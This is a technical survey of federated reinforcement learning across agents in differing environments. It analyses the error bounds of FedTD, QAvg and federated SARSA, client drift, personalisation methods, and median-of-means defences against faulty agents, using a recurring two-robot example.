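where $\tau_\beta$ is the mixing time, defined much as in the single-agent theorem. This expression does not contain $N$, so here the theorem promises a smaller error from the mean kernel as agents join, but no reduction in noise.

The published mean-kernel term is much larger than necessary. In the experiments, $1-q^K$ is about 0.01, which makes $B_1$ about 100 times the single-agent mismatch term if $\Lambda$ equals $\Delta$. Under this bound, a federation would need about 10,000 agents to match the guarantee for one agent working alone.

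The extra factor comes from one loose step in the appendix proof, which replaces the finite sum $1+q+\dots+q^{K-1}$ by the infinite sum $1/(1-q)$. Keeping the finite sum, $(1-q^K)/(1-q)$, cancels the small denominator and leaves

$$\frac{\gamma\Lambda\sqrt{|S|}}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt N}.$$

This is the single-agent term with $\Lambda/\sqrt N$ in place of $\Delta$. The improvement with $\sqrt N$ is therefore sound given the assumption, and it starts with the first few agents. (The proof also inherits the questionable premise that a transition matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1.)

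### A claimed gain from many local steps

Beikmohammadi and colleagues also argue that federation reduces the part of the error that depends on $\Delta$, by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ compared with a single agent. They let $K$ grow without limit and choose the step size

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\gamma C}},$$

so that $\alpha^2\gamma^2C = \gamma$. They then take $1-q^K$ to be 1, on the grounds that $q^K$ vanishes as $K$ grows. The drift term becomes $\gamma\Delta\sqrt{|S|}/(1-\gamma)$, which at $\gamma=0.8$ would be a fifth of the single-agent term.

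The trouble is that $C$ itself depends on $K$. A transition matrix has 1 as an eigenvalue, so $C_P$ and $C_\mu$ are each at least 1 and $C$ is at least $e^{2K}$. The chosen step size therefore shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-K}$, and $K$ steps of that size hardly change the estimate. As $K$ grows, $q^K$ tends to 1 instead of 0, and the denominator that they take to be 1 tends to 0. Since $1-q^K$ is then close to $K\alpha(1-\gamma)$, the drift term is approximately

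$$\frac{\gamma\Delta\sqrt{|S|}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{1}{K\alpha},$$

the single-agent term multiplied by $1/(K\alpha)$. For $K=10$ and $\gamma=0.8$, the multiplier is about 2,000 even with the smallest possible $C$, and it grows exponentially with $K$. The claimed gain does not follow from the theorem.

A weaker version of the claim holds if $K$ stays fixed and the step size $\alpha$ is reduced far enough. The drift term falls in proportion to $\alpha$ and eventually drops below the single-agent term. With the tighter form of the mean-kernel term, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$, the total bias also falls as agents join.

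The exponential constant is probably an artefact of the proof. If all the matrices have norms of at most 1, as the proof assumes elsewhere, one can turn a product of $l$ copies of the true update matrix into a product of $l$ copies of an agent's by exchanging one factor at a time. Each exchange changes the product by at most $\alpha\gamma\Delta$. Adding up these changes over a round gives, for small $\alpha$, a drift of at most about

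$$\frac{\alpha\gamma^2\Delta^2(K-1)\sqrt{|S|}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With ten states, $\Delta=0.1$ and $K=10$, this is 0.02, or less than 0.01 per state. The published drift term is at least 2.5 million for the same settings, although no state in this environment can have a value above 5.

### Experiments with artificial noise

The experiments use the random ten-state environment described earlier. For each agent, Beikmohammadi and colleagues add a perturbation of size at most $\Delta$ to the true matrix, then adjust the result so that every row is again a probability distribution. They measure the root-mean-square difference between the server's estimate and the true values, averaged over five random seeds. The number of agents ranges from 1 to 100 and $\Delta$ from 0.01 to 1.

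The error rises with $\Delta$ and falls as the number of agents grows. Independent and Markovian sampling give almost the same final error. With 20 agents and $\Delta=0.1$, averaging after every ten local steps gives the same error as averaging after every step, with a tenth of the communication. This result agrees with the small drift calculated above and would be surprising if the exponential constant were realistic.

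These results show that errors cancel when they scatter around the truth. They are not evidence that the errors of real simulators or robots scatter this way, because the experimenters built each agent's environment by adding noise to the true one. This guarantees the key assumption, apart from any shift that adjusting the rows introduces when the noise is large. Adding agents also averages away sampling noise, so a smaller total error doesn't show how much of the bias has gone. A more demanding test would also give all the agents one common perturbation. The error should then level off as agents are added, according to the exact error formula.

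### One average for a common environment, another for a fleet

The result depends on when the agents average. The two robots with failure rates of 0 and 10% arrive at 10.26 if they average after every step. If they learn separately, the robot that never fails arrives at 20 and the other at 6.90, and averaging these final values gives 13.45. Neither result involves sampling error, so more data would not change them.

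If both robots are imperfect copies of one machine that fails on 5% of fast steps, 10.26 is correct and 13.45 is 3.2 too high. If each robot stays on its own track, 13.45 is the fleet's true mean value and 10.26 is the value for a robot that isn't in the fleet. The same two numbers appeared under domain randomisation, for the same reason, depending on whether the simulator drew the failure rate once per episode or at every step.

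Much of the literature works with the average environment. *Best of Both Worlds in Federated LSA* (Labbi, Mangold and Moulines, 2026) describes earlier work on federated TD learning as converging to the value function of a "mixture environment", and notes that such methods seek a single solution for all agents. One of those earlier papers, *Federated TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Environmental Heterogeneity* (2024), lets the agents differ in both rewards and transition kernels, and bounds how far apart the solutions of their separate learning problems can be. A shared solution is therefore useful to each agent when the environments are close, although it is still an approximation.

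### Averaged Q-learning

FedTD(0) only evaluates a policy. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity*, study agents that also have to find one. Their algorithm, QAvg, gives every agent a table of Q-values. Each agent makes $K$ local updates of the form

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta_t)\,Q_i(s,a)+\eta_t\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_i(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')\right],$$

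and the server then replaces all the tables with their average. The analysis uses the exact expectation over next states, so there is no sampling noise, and every agent updates every entry.

With $K=1$, all agents start each update from the same table. The average of their updates contains the kernels only through their mean:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{s'}P_i(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')=\sum_{s'}\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

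Each round is therefore an ordinary update in the average environment, which Jin and colleagues call imaginary because it need not match any agent's. They prove that QAvg converges to the optimal Q-function of this environment for any finite $K$. With $\eta_t = 2/((1-\gamma)(t+K))$, the largest error after $t$ local updates is at most

$$\frac{16\gamma K}{(1-\gamma)^3(t+K)}.$$

As the step size shrinks, the drift between rounds vanishes, so $K$ affects only the speed of convergence. In the paper's test on a small grid with a cliff and varying wind, QAvg had the same mean return, 129.55, for every $K$ from 1 to 16. Averaging only after the agents had trained separately gave 129.12.

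Jin and colleagues want a shared policy with the highest mean return over the agents' own environments. The optimal policy for the average environment may not be that policy. For the two robots, the average environment has a 5% failure rate, so QAvg assigns a lower value to driving fast than to driving slowly. Both robots therefore drive slowly and earn 12 each. If both drove fast, they would earn 20 and 6.90, or 13.45 on average, so driving fast is the best shared policy for this fleet.

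Averaging separately trained Q-functions doesn't find it either. The robot that never fails learns a Q-value of 20 for a fast step and 19.6 for a slow one. The other robot learns 11.26 and 12, which are the values if it drives slowly afterwards. The averages are 15.6 for a fast step and 15.8 for a slow one, so the robots would again drive slowly. The 13.45 came from evaluating one fixed policy in both environments, whereas these averages combine the values of two different policies.

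### How much return heterogeneity costs QAvg

To measure the effect of heterogeneity, Jin and colleagues generated a central kernel $P_0$ and a further kernel $P_i$ for each agent. An agent's environment was the mixture

$$P_i^{\kappa}=(1-\kappa)P_0+\kappa P_i,$$

so that all environments are identical at $\kappa=0$ and differ more as $\kappa$ grows. The table shows the return of the policy learned by QAvg, with four local updates between rounds, averaged over 16,000 random seeds. The random problems had five agents and a discount factor of 0.9.

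| Heterogeneity $\kappa$ | Random problems | Windy grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.42 | 133.97 |
| 0.2 | 35.23 | 133.97 |
| 0.4 | 34.80 | 133.97 |
| 0.6 | 34.14 | 133.96 |
| 0.8 | 33.29 | 133.65 |

The return falls by 6% on the random problems and hardly changes on the grid. One likely reason is that an error in value doesn't reduce the return unless it changes which action the agent chooses. Whether 6% is a small loss depends on the return an arbitrary policy would get on the same problems.

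The scores measure performance in the central environment $P_0$ rather than in the agents' own environments, because computing the best shared policy for the fleet was infeasible. The table therefore applies to the question about a common true environment. The test is somewhat harder than adding noise to $P_0$, because the extra kernels are not centred on it. With many more agents, the average kernel would approach a mixture of $P_0$ and the random generator's mean kernel, so part of the error would remain.

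Jin and colleagues also replaced the tables with neural networks and averaged the networks' parameters. They tested this on four simulated control tasks, varying the length of a pole or a leg between agents. The averaged policies did better than policies trained alone, both across all the agents' environments and in newly generated ones. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this version, because averaging the parameters of two networks is not the same as averaging their outputs. The benefit may also come from more varied training, much as in domain randomisation, and have little to do with cancelling errors. An averaged policy draws on training with many pole or leg lengths, while each policy trained alone was trained with only one.

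### A route that exists in neither environment

To connect the average environment to the fleet's performance, Jin and colleagues state that no policy does better in it than the policy does on average across the real ones. For every policy $\pi$ and state $s$, their first lemma claims

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N V_i^{\pi}(s)\ \ge\ V_I^{\pi}(s),$$

where $V_I^\pi$ is the value in the average environment. QAvg would then maximise a guaranteed minimum for the fleet. The two robots fit this claim, since 13.45 is more than 10.26. The claim is false in general, however, as an example with three states shows.

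Suppose a robot starts in room A and has to pass through room B to reach a charging station C. It earns a reward of 1 per step at C, where it stays, and nothing elsewhere. At one site only the door from B to C is locked, and at the other only the door from A to B is locked. The robot never reaches C at either site, so its value is 0 at both.

In the average environment, each door lets the robot through half the time. With a discount factor of 0.95, C is worth 20, and the other two values satisfy

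$$V(B)=0.95\left[\tfrac12V(B)+\tfrac12\cdot20\right],\qquad V(A)=0.95\left[\tfrac12V(A)+\tfrac12V(B)\right].$$

This gives $V(B)=18.10$ and $V(A)=16.37$. The average environment contains a route from A to C that exists at neither site. The fleet's true mean value is 0, far below the supposed minimum of 16.37.

The appendix proof writes each value function as a sum over powers of the transition matrix and then uses the inequality

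$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N P_i^k\ \ge\ \left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N P_i\right)^{k}$$

for every entry, without justifying it. The inequality holds for non-negative numbers. It covers the fast robots because their chance of surviving $k$ steps is just the number $(1-f)^k$. For matrices it can fail at the second power. In the example, the chance of getting from A to C in two steps is 0 at both sites but 1/4 in the average environment. Squaring the average produces the mixed product $P_1P_2$, which describes a robot that takes one step at the first site and the next step at the second.

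The mistake doesn't affect the proof that QAvg converges, which doesn't use the lemma, but it does remove the guarantee that the resulting policy is good for the fleet. A separate lemma still bounds the difference between the two values by $\gamma\kappa_1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\kappa_1$ measures how far the agents' kernels are from their mean. That bound is useful only when the environments are very similar. In the three-room example, it allows a difference of 760, although no state is worth more than 20.

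Averaging can do more damage by creating a route that exists at neither site than by getting a failure rate wrong. Suppose the robot can also stay in A and do useful work there for 0.6 per step, which is worth 12. QAvg assigns a value of 16.37 to the attempt to reach C, so its policy tries to get there. At one site the robot gets stuck in B, and at the other it keeps pushing against a locked door. Both robots receive no reward, although either would have learned to stay in A from its own data. The average would be correct if the doors at a single site opened and closed at random, independently at every step.

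### Agents that visit a state more often count for more

QAvg updates every entry of the table in every round, so all agents have equal influence. A robot that learns by driving updates only the states it visits, and this changes the environment that the average represents. Mangold, Berthier and Moulines (2025), in *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents*, take this into account for SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next. They approximate the Q-function by a linear function with parameters $\theta$, and show that the point $\theta_\star$ to which the shared parameters converge must satisfy

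$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[\bar A_i(\theta_\star)\,\theta_\star+\bar b_i(\theta_\star)\right]=0.$$

The expression in brackets is agent $i$'s average update over the states and actions it visits in the long run. Each agent's average update can be nonzero, but together they cancel. Mangold and colleagues therefore do not need to assume that the federation behaves like one agent in the average environment. When the policy is fixed and each state has its own value, the condition amounts to averaging the kernels with weights that depend on how often each agent visits the state.

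This can tip a decision in the running example. Suppose a robot that breaks down spends ten steps in a repair shop before it can drive again. The robot with a 10% failure rate is then off the track about half the time and makes half as many updates as the robot that never fails. With small steps, the combined data have a failure rate of

$$\frac{1\times0+0.5\times0.10}{1.5}=3.3\%,$$

and the shared estimate for driving fast settles at 12.2 instead of 10.26. Since driving slowly is worth 12, the robots would now choose to drive fast. The estimate is too high for a common environment with a 5% failure rate even though the two kernels are perfectly centred on it, because the robot that breaks down more often contributes less data about breakdowns. Agents could correct this by also reporting how often they visited each state, so that the server can average the change per visit instead of the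 total change.

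## What do differences between agents cost, and when should each keep its own policy?

Averaging after every step keeps the agents' estimates close together, but it requires every agent to send a message at every step. Most federated methods reduce communication by letting each agent take many local steps between rounds. Each agent's estimate then moves towards the values for its own environment, and the server's average can converge to the wrong values. Researchers call this client drift. Smaller steps or more frequent averaging reduce it, but they don't help when the agents need different policies. In that case each agent may do better with its own policy.

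### How drift moves the average

Consider again the two robots that always drive fast, one of which never fails while the other fails on 10% of its steps. Learning alone, they would arrive at the values $V_1 = 20$ and $V_2 = 6.90$. If robot $i$ starts from a shared estimate and takes $K$ local steps of size $\alpha$, it covers on average a fraction

$$w_i = 1-\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{V_i}\right)^{K}$$

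of the distance to $V_i$. The server's estimate stops changing, on average, when the two robots' movements cancel, which happens at

$$\frac{w_1V_1+w_2V_2}{w_1+w_2}.$$

The table shows the result for a step size of 0.1.

| Local steps per round ($K$) | Distance covered by the robot that never fails | Distance covered by the other robot | Shared estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 10.26 |
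| 10 | 4.9% | 13.6% | 10.36 |
| 50 | 22% | 52% | 10.82 |
| 200 | 63% | 95% | 12.15 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 100% | 13.43 |

With one local step, the robot that fails moves almost three times as large a fraction of the way to its own value as the other robot does, so the shared estimate lies closer to the failing robot's value. With a very large number of steps, both robots reach their own values before each round ends, and the estimate approaches the plain mean of 13.45. Above about 180 local steps, the estimate exceeds 12, the value of driving slowly, so drift alone would make the robots choose to drive fast. A smaller step size reduces the drift. At $\alpha = 0.01$, 50 local steps give an estimate of 10.31 instead of 10.82.

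Drift is an error if the aim is to estimate the value in the average environment (10.26). But it moves the estimate toward the fleet's mean value of driving fast (13.45), so it helps if that is the aim.

### When do more agents speed up learning?

Wang, Yang and Su (2024), in *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments*, measure drift against the optimal Q-function of the average environment. In their setting, each of $N$ agents draws a fresh sample for every state and action at each update, and the server averages the Q-tables after every $K$ updates. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound the largest error after $T$ updates by

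$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\,\underbrace{e^{-\frac12\sqrt{(1-\gamma)\alpha T}}}_{\text{starting error}}+\underbrace{\alpha(K-1)\kappa}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{\alpha/N}}_{\text{sampling noise}}\right].$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how far any agent's next-state probabilities are from the average. (The paper defines it as the largest difference in a single probability, but reports a value of 1.2 in an experiment, which only a sum of differences can reach.)

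To reach an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, the step size has to be small enough for both the noise and the drift, and smaller steps mean slower learning. The noise sets the stricter limit as long as

$$N(K-1)\ \lesssim\ \frac{1}{\kappa\,\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Below this threshold, each of the $N$ agents needs about $SA/(N(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$ samples for $S$ states and $A$ actions, so doubling the number of agents halves the data each one needs (a linear speed-up). Above the threshold, each agent needs about $\kappa SAK/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon)$ samples. This number grows with the number of local steps $K$ but doesn't depend on $N$, so adding agents no longer reduces it.

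With $\gamma = 0.95$, $\kappa = 0.1$ and a tolerated error of 1, the threshold is roughly 4,000. A hundred agents could then take about 40 local steps per round, but a thousand agents could take only about five. A larger federation therefore has to communicate more often for each added agent to speed up learning.

Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound, using an example with two states and no decisions. Half the agents always stay in their present state, and the other half switch states at every step. With more than one local step per round and any constant step size in the range they consider, the error after a long run is at least of order

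$$\frac{K}{(1-\gamma)T}.$$

A very small step size leaves too much of the starting error, while with a larger one, drift causes an error of at least this order. With averaging after every step, the error in this example would fall exponentially.

They conclude that taking several local steps will eventually require $K$ times as much data as averaging after every step. This seems too strong for ordinary learning problems, because the transitions in their example are deterministic and so produce no sampling noise. With noise, their upper bound falls only like $1/\sqrt{NT}$, slower than $K/T$, so noise outweighs drift in a long enough run. Their threshold implies the same, because it rises as the required accuracy becomes stricter. The slowdown matters most in short runs with many agents and many local steps. The proof also covers only constant step sizes, though they conjecture that decreasing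 ones leave similar errors.

### An error that falls and then rises

Wang and colleagues gave each of 20 agents its own random maze with 25 cells and set the discount factor to 0.99. With constant step sizes between 0.05 and 0.9, the error in the shared Q-values fell quickly at first, then rose again and levelled off. When all the agents had the same maze, the error did not rise again, and the number of local steps hardly mattered.

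The two robots show one way this can happen. Suppose they take 50 local steps per round, with a step size of 0.1, and start from an estimate of 0. The estimate climbs towards 10.82, passing the average environment's value of 10.26 on the way. It is 0.11 from that value after six rounds but ends up 0.57 away, so stopping early would give a better answer than training to the end.

Starting with a large step size and later switching to a small one can exploit this pattern. In the mazes, a small constant step size of about 0.007 reduced the error from about 100 to 24 in 20,000 updates. Using 0.05 for the first 5,550 updates and then the small step size reduced it to 2.75. But Wang and colleagues found the best time to switch from the error curve, which requires knowing the correct Q-values, and they leave open how to estimate that time in practice.

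### Which errors vanish and which remain?

Papers on federated learning often report a bias due to heterogeneity that more data cannot remove. This bias can combine two errors. The drift error is the distance between the server's estimate and the shared solution, where the agents' average updates cancel. The sharing gap is the distance between that shared solution and an agent's own. For the two robots with 50 local steps, the drift error is 0.57 and the sharing gaps are 9.74 and 3.36, so removing the drift would leave most of each robot's error.

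*Federated TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Environmental Heterogeneity*, which first appeared in 2023, showed that additional agents reduce sampling noise when their environments are similar. Its error bound does not go to zero, however. Zhang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Finite-Time Analysis of On-Policy Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning*, extended this kind of result from a fixed policy to SARSA. After $T$ steps with decreasing step sizes, the squared distance from each agent's own solution is at most of order

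$$\frac{1}{NT}+(\epsilon_p+\epsilon_r)^2,$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The largest differences between the agents' transition kernels and rewards are $\epsilon_p$ and $\epsilon_r$. The noise vanishes, but the heterogeneity term does not. Part of that term is unavoidable, because no single answer can match several different solutions. Zhang and colleagues also tested the algorithm in simulation and found it robust to heterogeneity, but they used a discount factor of 0.2. The weights of all future rewards then add up to only 0.25, so the agents hardly needed to plan ahead, and differences between kernels had little chance to accumulate.

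*SCAFFLSA* (Mangold, Samsonov and colleagues, 2024) separates the two errors for policy evaluation. It gives an exact formula for the drift error, which reduces to the weighted average above for the two robots, and a method to remove that error. Each agent stores a correction and adds it to every local update. At the end of a round, the agent compares its estimate with the server's average and adjusts the correction so that it will end the next round closer to that average.

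At the shared solution of 10.26, the robot that never fails would raise its estimate by 0.049 per step, and the other would lower its own by the same amount. Once the corrections have adjusted to cancel these changes, both robots stay at 10.26 on average, even over 50 local steps. The number of rounds needed then grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, rather than in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ as it does without the corrections.

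In simulations with agents split evenly between two environments, plain averaging with many local steps stopped improving at about the error the formula predicted, while the corrected version kept improving until noise dominated. But the correction does not reduce the sharing gap, and it moves the estimate away from the fleet's true mean value if each robot stays on its own track.

Two papers from late 2025 reached similar limits using other methods. In *Parameter-Free Federated TD Learning with Markov Noise in Heterogeneous Environments*, the agents communicate after every step, so they don't drift. The server also keeps a running average of all its past estimates, so the step size doesn't have to depend on unknown properties of the environments. The squared noise still falls like $1/(NT)$.

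In the other paper, Mangold and colleagues analyzed SARSA again and showed that the drift error disappears with one local step per round. With more local steps, it shrinks as the step size is reduced. Zhang and colleagues' earlier bound included a bias even with one local step. In tests on small random problems, drift was minor with 100 local steps and large with 10,000.

The SARSA theorems assume that the policy changes only slightly when the estimated Q-values change. Taken literally, the condition in Mangold and colleagues' proof is so strict that, with two actions, the policy can choose the better one at most about 50.1% of the time. They note that SARSA may fail to converge without such a condition. They also report good results with neural networks on CartPole, but all the agents had copies of the same task, so the test provides little evidence about differences between environments.

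| Result | What vanishes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Federated TD (2023) | Sampling noise | Bias that grows with heterogeneity |
| Zhang and colleagues, SARSA | Sampling noise | Bias that grows with heterogeneity, even at $K=1$ |
| Mangold and colleagues, corrected TD | Drift; noise as steps shrink | Sharing gap |
| *Parameter-Free Federated TD Learning* | Sampling noise; no drift arises | Sharing gap |
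| Mangold and colleagues, SARSA | Drift and noise as steps shrink | Sharing gap |

### What a separate policy is worth

Only personalisation can close the sharing gap. If each of the two robots knows its own failure rate, the one that never fails drives fast and earns 20, while the one that fails on 10% of fast steps drives slowly and earns 12, for a mean of 16. Under the best single policy, both drive fast and earn 13.45 on average. The whole gain from personalisation goes to the robot that sometimes fails, which earns 12 instead of 6.90.

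Zhang and colleagues suggest the simplest way to personalise, in which each agent starts from the federation's solution and then continues training on its own data. The federation provides a rough solution quickly, and local training removes the sharing gap. Other methods decide in advance which parts of the learned model the agents share.

### Shared representations with local heads

For two robots with different failure rates, the failed state has zero value, and only the value of the working state differs. The robots could share the knowledge of which states are good, and each learn a single number for how good those states are.

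*Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training* turns this idea into an actor-critic algorithm. Each agent's value function has the form

$$V_i(s)\approx\phi(s)^{\top}B\,\omega_i.$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of $d$ known features of the state. The shared matrix $B$ condenses them into $r$ combinations, and the head $\omega_i$ contains agent $i$'s own $r$ weights. If $d$ is 100 and $r$ is 5, each agent fits five numbers of its own instead of 100. In every round, each agent updates its head, its policy and its copy of $B$, and the server averages only the copies of $B$. The paper calls this approach joint linear approximation.

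The theorem assumes that the agents' value functions share such a structure whatever policies they follow. Under this assumption, the average squared error of the critics and the average squared gradient of the policies over $T$ rounds fall like $1/\sqrt{TN}$. When the gradient is small, small changes to a policy would hardly improve it, but another policy may still be better.

The linear speed-up that the paper claims for this rate is in rounds of communication, and it requires each agent to take $N^2$ steps per round. Going from one agent to ten cuts the rounds to a tenth but requires 100 times as many steps per round, so every agent needs ten times as much data. The theorem therefore doesn't show that agents need less data when they learn together.

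Jin and colleagues used a related idea, an environment embedding, in a neural-network version of their method. The agents share most of the policy network, and a separate layer represents the environment. For the robots, the embedding could be a single number representing the failure rate. This resembles rapid motor adaptation, except that the agent learns the description of its environment through training instead of inferring it from its latest movements.

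### Six hopping robots

The experiment in *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training* used six copies of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with identical physics. An action map rearranged the commands for the three joints and multiplied them by a fixed factor before they reached the robot. In the distinct case, every agent had its own map. In the grouped case, three agents shared one map and the other three shared another.

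The researchers trained neural networks with PPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm. The agents learned alone, averaged their whole networks after every ten episodes, or averaged only the lower layers (the trunk) and kept their own output layers. The table gives the returns from three random seeds after 400,000 steps per agent, relative to averaging the whole network.

| Arrangement | Six distinct maps | Two maps, three agents each |
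|---|---|---|
| Average the whole network | 1 | 1 |
| Learn alone | 1.44 | 0.69 |
| Share the trunk, keep local heads | 3.78 | 1.40 |

With six different maps, plain averaging did worse than learning alone, but with two maps it did better. Sharing only the trunk was best in both cases, and its advantage over plain averaging was largest when the agents differed most.

The test suits the method unusually well because the agents differ only in how the robot interprets their commands, and the output layer can largely undo that difference by rearranging and rescaling its outputs. Lee and colleagues' robot arms, which shared a policy but had a small local model to turn displacements into commands, differed in a similar way. Local output layers might help less with a robot on slippery ground, which may also need to move differently. The experiment also did not test the obvious alternative for the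 grouped case, averaging only among agents with the same map. The neural-network version also differs from the algorithm that the theorem covers.

The researchers then reused the trunk from the distinct case for a new agent without an action map. When they froze the trunk and trained only new output layers, about 1.5% of the parameters, the agent reached a return of 1,328, compared with 245 for an agent trained from scratch. With weaker commands than any in the original training, the returns were 701 and 200. Training the whole network from the same starting point gave lower returns than keeping the trunk frozen. The comparison excludes the data that the six original agents needed to learn the trunk, so the benefit matters mainly for fleets that keep adding robots.

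### Learning a good starting point

Meta-learning trains the agents to find a starting point from which each can adapt quickly. Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon (2026), in *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, maximise

$$F(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i\big(\theta+\eta\nabla J_i(\theta)\big),$$

where $J_i(\theta)$ is agent $i$'s expected return with policy parameters $\theta$. The expression in brackets is the agent's policy after one step of size $\eta$ in the direction that most improves its own return. The federation therefore judges a starting point by how well the agents do after this step.

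A good starting point for adaptation can be a poor policy in itself. Suppose each of the two robots has a policy with one parameter, the probability of driving fast, and adapts it in one step with $\eta = 0.1$. If they start from the best shared policy, always driving fast, the robot that fails on 10% of fast steps lowers its probability only to 0.82 and earns 7.2. If they start from 0.3, that robot reaches 0 and earns 12, while the other reaches 1 and earns 20 (0 and 1 are the limits of the range). Yet before adaptation, a probability of 0.3 earns only 11.8 on average, less than the 13.45 of the best shared policy.

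Beikmohammadi and colleagues prove that their algorithm reaches a point where the expected squared gradient of $F$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in a number of rounds proportional to $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$. The number of local steps per round grows like $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$. A tolerance four times as strict takes eight times as many rounds, with twice as many local steps in each. They don't need to assume that the environments are similar, because bounded rewards and a smooth policy already limit how much the agents' gradients can differ. But the result doesn't guarantee good adapted policies, because even the best starting point may be of little use if the environments have little in common.

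The exact gradient of $F$ includes second derivatives of the return, because changing the starting point also changes the direction of the adaptation step. Estimating these derivatives from sampled trajectories was the main practical difficulty in the experiments. Leaving them out reduces the computation per update but can leave an error proportional to $\eta$, however long training lasts. In simulated navigation tasks, agents that had not taken part in training could adapt from the learned starting point with about a tenth of the data they would have needed on their own.

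### When is it better to learn alone?

An agent that learns alone has more sampling noise but no sharing gap. Which matters more depends on how much data it has. Suppose half of a large fleet of robots fails on 1% of fast steps and the other half on 5%. The pooled estimate of 3% is wrong by two percentage points for every robot. A robot's own estimate becomes more accurate than the pooled one, on average, after about 25 fast steps if its failure rate is 1%, and after about 119 if it is 5%. With failure rates of 1% and 2%, the pooled estimate is off by half a percentage point, and the robots would need about 400 and 780 fast steps, respectively, before their own estimates were more accurate.

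More accurate estimates help only if they improve decisions. At 1% and 2%, all the robots should drive fast, so even a robot with unlimited data would gain nothing by leaving the federation. At 1% and 5%, the pooled estimate makes the less reliable robots drive fast and lose 1.74 each, so they have good reason to rely on their own data once they have enough.

A robot can also combine its own estimate with the fleet's. For a robot with a 5% failure rate, the two have the same average squared error after 119 fast steps. Taking their midpoint halves that error, because the noise in the robot's own estimate is independent of the error in the fleet's. Learning alone is therefore best mainly when an agent has plenty of data, needs a different policy from the others, and shares no useful structure with them. In the Hopper experiment, learning alone beat averaging the whole network in the distinct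 case, but it never beat sharing the trunk.

The robots that most need their own policy may also break down the most while learning it. At a failure rate of 5%, those 119 fast steps involve about six breakdowns. A fleet could reduce this number by sharing information other than the failure rate, such as how wheel slip relates to the risk of failure. Each robot could then estimate its own risk from the slip it measures while driving slowly.

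## Can a federation cope with faulty agents and protect its worst-off members?

Pooling data helps a fleet only if the data are genuine. A broken sensor, a software bug or an intruder can make a robot send the server numbers that have nothing to do with its track. Researchers call an agent adversarial, or Byzantine, if it may send anything. They usually assume the worst case, in which the agent knows the algorithm and everyone's data and colludes with other adversarial agents. A method that withstands such an agent also withstands an ordinary fault.

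In papers on faulty agents, robustness means that the aggregation rule can withstand false messages. This differs from worst-case training, which prepares a policy for changes in the environment that fall within an uncertainty set. A robot prepared for a 5% failure rate can still learn wrong values from a faulty teammate, and a server that ignores every false message will still learn wrong values if all the honest robots trained in the same bad simulator.

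### What one false report does to an average

Suppose 99 robots correctly report that driving fast is worth 10.26, and the hundredth reports $x$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{average} &= \frac{99\times 10.26+x}{100} = 10.16+0.01x,\\
x=185 &\;\Rightarrow\; \text{average}=12.01,\\
x=10{,}000 &\;\Rightarrow\; \text{average}=110.16.
\end{aligned}$$

A report of 185 is enough to make all hundred robots drive fast, and a larger one can move the average by any amount. The server could notice the fault here because no true value can exceed 20. If the server capped all reports at 20, changing the decision would take 18 false ones. Gradients and neural-network parameters have no such natural limit.

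The median would stay at 10.26 whatever the last robot sent, but it can be wrong even when every robot reports its data correctly. If each robot takes only ten fast steps, each with a 5% chance of failure, about 60% of the robots will have no failures, so the median estimate of the failure rate will be zero.

A median of means avoids this. The server divides the 100 robots into ten groups, averages the reports within each group, and takes the median of the ten averages. Each group average is based on 100 steps and will usually be near 5%. A faulty robot can spoil only its own group's average, so the median is safe as long as fewer than half of the groups contain a faulty robot. Using more groups tolerates more faults, but makes each group smaller and its average less reliable.

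### Robust Fed-Q

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, build the median of means into Q-learning. All $N$ agents have the same environment, and each has a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action. Their algorithm, Robust Fed-Q, repeats three steps:

1. The server sends its Q-table to every agent.
2. Each agent leaves the table unchanged, draws a batch of next states for every state and action, and reports the average Q-learning target for each.
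3. For each entry of the table, the server takes the median of means of the reports and moves its own estimate part of the way towards it.

Here all the agents estimate the same numbers from the same table, whereas in most federated methods each agent updates its own table many times between rounds. The honest agents' reports therefore differ only by sampling noise. An adversarial agent can do subtle damage only by keeping its reports within that noise, and larger batches limit this damage by reducing the noise.

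If a share $b$ of the agents is adversarial and each agent draws $T$ samples per state and action, the largest error in the final Q-table is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{5/2}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{NT}}+\sqrt{\frac{b}{T}}\,\right],$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is ordinary sampling noise and the second is the harm that adversarial agents can do. Both vanish as $T$ grows, so with enough data the adversarial agents do no lasting damage. Adding agents reduces only the noise. If 1% of the agents are always adversarial, the two terms are equal at 100 agents, and a larger federation improves the guarantee very little.

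The number of communication rounds is proportional to $\log(NT)/(1-\gamma)$. Doubling the data at $\gamma=0.95$ adds only about 14 rounds, times a constant.

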